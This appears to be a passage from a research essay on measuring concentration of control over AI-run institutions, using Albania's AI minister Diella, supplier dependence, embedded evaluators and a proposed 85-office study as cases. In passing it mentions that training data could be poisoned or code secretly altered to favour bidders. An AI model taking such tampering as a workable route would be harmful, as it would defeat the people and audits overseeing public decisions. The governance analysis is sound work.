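Testing any of these hypotheses requires a measure of how concentrated control is. One candidate is the effective number of controllers, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares of control. The political scientists Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera used the same formula in 1979 to count parties, so that a party with two seats would not count as much as one with two hundred.

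Suppose an AI-run hospital had 100 major disputes last year, of which the director won 70, the health ministry 20 and the doctors' union 10. Their shares are .7, .2 and .1, and the squares of those shares add up to .49 + .04 + .01 = .54. The effective number of controllers is 1 / .54, or about 1.85, slightly fewer than two equal controllers, although three parties won disputes. If four parties had each won a quarter of the disputes, the squares would add up to .25 and the effective number would be 4.

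The shares have to describe who prevailed, not who holds votes. On a board that decides by majority, a member with 70 percent of the votes wins every time, so the board has one controller. If the other two members held 20 and 10 percent, the formula applied to vote shares would give 1.85.

Counting agencies can overstate how dispersed control is when they share a supplier. Suppose a country's tax, police, welfare and procurement agencies each settle a quarter of its disputed decisions, and all four use one supplier's model. Counting the agencies gives four controllers, but there may be only one if the supplier can change how the model behaves in all four and the agencies can neither detect the change nor switch suppliers. The next table covers the cases in between, where the supplier settles some of the decisions and the agencies divide the rest equally.

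| Share of decisions the supplier settles | Share each agency settles | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 3.2 |
| 80% | 5% | 1.5 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 |

A little influence for the supplier raises the number, because the supplier becomes a fifth controller, but once its influence passes 20 percent, any further increase lowers the number. A supplier may never have used its power to change the model. In that case, the record of past disputes would put the country in the top row even if the supplier could move it to the bottom row tomorrow. Researchers should report both figures, four and one, along with the contract terms and technical safeguards that make one or the other more realistic.

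A shared model can also make agencies act alike when nobody is controlling them. If the model misreads a common foreign surname, all four agencies may turn away the same people without anyone at the supplier intending or noticing it. This shared error is not concentrated control, but it removes some of the protection that separate agencies would otherwise provide.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would rid public procurement of corruption. Diella is far from running procurement by itself, but the case is useful because researchers would have to answer the same questions about any AI-run institution: who built the system, who can change it and who can overrule it.

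Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online service portal. According to DESIblitz, the developers trained a version of OpenAI's GPT model further for their own purpose.

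The cabinet decree made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The constitution requires every minister to be a natural person, so the system is not legally a member of the cabinet. In practice, AKSHI's staff work on the software. It is harder to establish how much Microsoft or OpenAI could change, because by October 2025 the government had given no details of the code, the training data or human supervision.

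Control of the software could matter a great deal. Kayser-Bril argues in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that someone could alter the code or poison the training data to favor certain bidders without leaving a trace. AKSHI's director of AI, Enio Kaso, told DESIblitz that the agency logs and monitors everything. Logs would make secret changes harder mainly if people outside AKSHI can read them.

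AKSHI is itself under investigation. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarizes findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and the suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. Whether or not the accusations are true, AKSHI maintains the software and also runs its own tenders, so it should not be the only body able to inspect the logs.

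Several people and bodies might overrule the system. DESIblitz reports that it is meant to help officials at four stages: drafting the terms of a purchase, deciding who may bid, setting a maximum price and checking documents. A human expert signs off at each stage, but the four sign-offs could come from four independent people or from a single official. Parliament could remove the government, but the opposition is weak. Fortune (2025) reports that the cabinet's program passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote.

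The courts are another possible check. The actor Anila Bisha sued over the avatar's use of her face and voice and asked for Diella's suspension. According to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend it immediately but allowed the case to proceed. A court could therefore restrict the avatar, though for reasons unrelated to how the state awards contracts.

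The government expanded its plans on 17 November 2026, when it presented a new model of centralized procurement, as Kalemi reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, state institutions will buy through a central purchasing operator, and AI will analyze risks and prepare documents. Diella will manage a virtual file on each business, so bidders will no longer have to gather their own paperwork. According to a headline the same day from the public broadcaster RTSH, Rama was encouraging local governments to move to the central system as well.

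Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on procurement alongside Diella. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes him as saying that, contrary to the original plan, anyone with concerns will be able to follow the process and check it by hand. That would be a much stronger safeguard if losing bidders could see the AI's recommendations, the officials' changes and the reasons for both, rather than only the final documents.

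The number of AI systems is a poor guide to how concentrated control is. Procurement will have two systems instead of one, but each municipality that joins gives up some of its own purchasing decisions. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Rama also announced 83 AI assistants, one for each Socialist member of parliament. If a single government agency controls all 83, they add very little to the number of independent controllers. The volume of work is also a poor guide. 24 Orë, in an article with the same title as Kalemi's, reported that a video of the avatar claimed about 20,000 interactions a day for its latest version, but these are conversations with citizens about public services, not decisions on tenders.

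Under the hypotheses, the single developer and the central purchasing operator suggest concentrated control. The human sign-offs and manual checks could suggest the opposite, depending on whom the people doing them answer to. These features don't establish who actually controls Albanian procurement. To find out, researchers would need a set of disputed tenders with the AI's recommendation, the officials' response, any appeal and the result. They would then focus on who wrote the system's instructions if officials accepted every recommendation, or on the officials if they often overrode the system in favor of the same few companies.

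### Outside auditors and embedded evaluators

Unelected experts can disperse control if they don't answer to the head of the institution. In September 2026, AI companies made commitments of this kind. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to this and OpenAI had promised to match it. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

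These commitments apply to the companies that develop AI, not to the courts or welfare offices that might use it. But a public body could adopt the same arrangements, and researchers would have to record who controls its auditors and evaluators and what they have the power to do. An auditor whom the chief executive chooses, pays and can dismiss adds little independent control, whereas a company needs the consent of an evaluator who can delay a new model without the chief executive's agreement. An auditor who can only publish findings falls between the two, but may still help employees, customers or legislators to object.

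Comparing institutions that have auditors with those that don't could be misleading, because a company that already shares control may be more willing to admit outsiders, just as some city coalitions chose the charters that suited them. Researchers would learn more from disagreements between evaluators and management. If evaluators recommended delaying ten models and management released all ten on schedule, the evaluators had no visible effect on those decisions. Researchers should also note who audits whom. If one accounting firm audited six developers, the developers would share a weakness even if their models were entirely separate.

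Rules that a legislature imposes avoid some of the self-selection problem. DW describes the European Union's AI Act as requiring a human decision-maker to review and sign off on AI that influences public administration. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Researchers could therefore measure control in public offices before and after those dates. Offices in Albania, which is not in the EU, could serve as a comparison unless they adopt the same rules early.

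### A test across 85 institutions

The test could count an institution as separate if it has its own budget, makes final decisions and doesn't share a boss with any other institution in the sample. Four agencies whose heads all report to the same minister would count as one, however many AI systems they run. To qualify as AI-run, an institution might have to let AI prepare and carry out at least half of its decisions in a sample month without a person rewriting them. Diella would not qualify on present evidence. Until enough institutions qualify, researchers could start with partly automated offices and record how much of the work AI does in each.

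The institutions should also do similar work. In a sample of 85 welfare offices, differences in control can't be due to the type of institution, as they could be in a sample that included both armies and libraries. The best starting point would be a list of every welfare office in several countries, because a sample of famous cases would include too many scandals.

For two years, researchers would follow the same issues in every office, such as who qualifies for help, which claims to investigate, how to handle appeals, which supplier to use and when to change the AI's instructions. For each dispute, they would record who took part and who prevailed, and then calculate the effective number of controllers. They would use the same procedure everywhere so that differences between offices didn't come from differences in method. In perhaps 20 offices, they could check whether the controllers they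 find in the system's logs match those named in interviews. An office with few disputes would need extra interviews with staff and claimants, because people may have kept quiet out of fear.

Control has to be scored separately from the features that are supposed to predict it. Otherwise the first hypothesis could be true by definition, because required approvals would be both the predictor and the evidence of dispersed control. Hawley's measure, the share of managers, had a similar weakness. One team should therefore record the features from contracts, organization charts and software permissions, while another records the disputes without seeing the first team's results.

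About 85 independent institutions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .3 at the usual 5 percent significance level. The calculation is ((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.31)² + 3, where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of detection, and 0.31 from the Fisher transformation of the correlation. Less favorable conditions would require more institutions.

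| Conditions | Institutions needed |
|---|---|
| One hypothesis, no error in the control scores | 85 |
| Five hypotheses, each at the 1 percent level to limit false positives | 125 |
| One hypothesis, with random error making up 40 percent of the variation in control scores | 144 |

All three figures are based on treating the institutions as independent cases, but institutions that share a supplier are not fully independent. If 17 welfare offices use the same model, an update, a price rise or a new restriction can change all of them at once. Similar scores across the 17 offices would then partly reflect one company's choice.

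Shared suppliers can greatly reduce the information a sample provides. Suppose five suppliers each serve 17 of the 85 offices, and differences between suppliers account for 10 percent of the variation in control scores. For a feature that the supplier determines, such as who can install updates, the standard adjustment divides the sample size by 1 + (17 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.6. The 85 offices then provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the chance of detecting a correlation of .3 falls from 80 to about 40 percent. The loss is much smaller for a feature that varies freely among each supplier's customers, such as seats for claimants on the board.

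Adding offices doesn't solve the problem if they use the same five suppliers. Under these assumptions, even thousands of offices would give researchers no more information than 50 independent ones. Researchers would need more suppliers, for example 13 with 17 offices each, which may be hard to find in a market that a few companies dominate. The offices may also share a cloud company, an auditor or a national ministry, and researchers would need to adjust for each of these separately.

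If a supplier shared by several offices suddenly reserved the right to change its model without permission, researchers could use a difference-in-differences study to compare those offices with offices that used other suppliers. The offices would not have chosen the change, so their own politics would be less likely to explain what followed. But the study would cover only one company's decision, so researchers would want to see the same result when a different supplier made a similar change.
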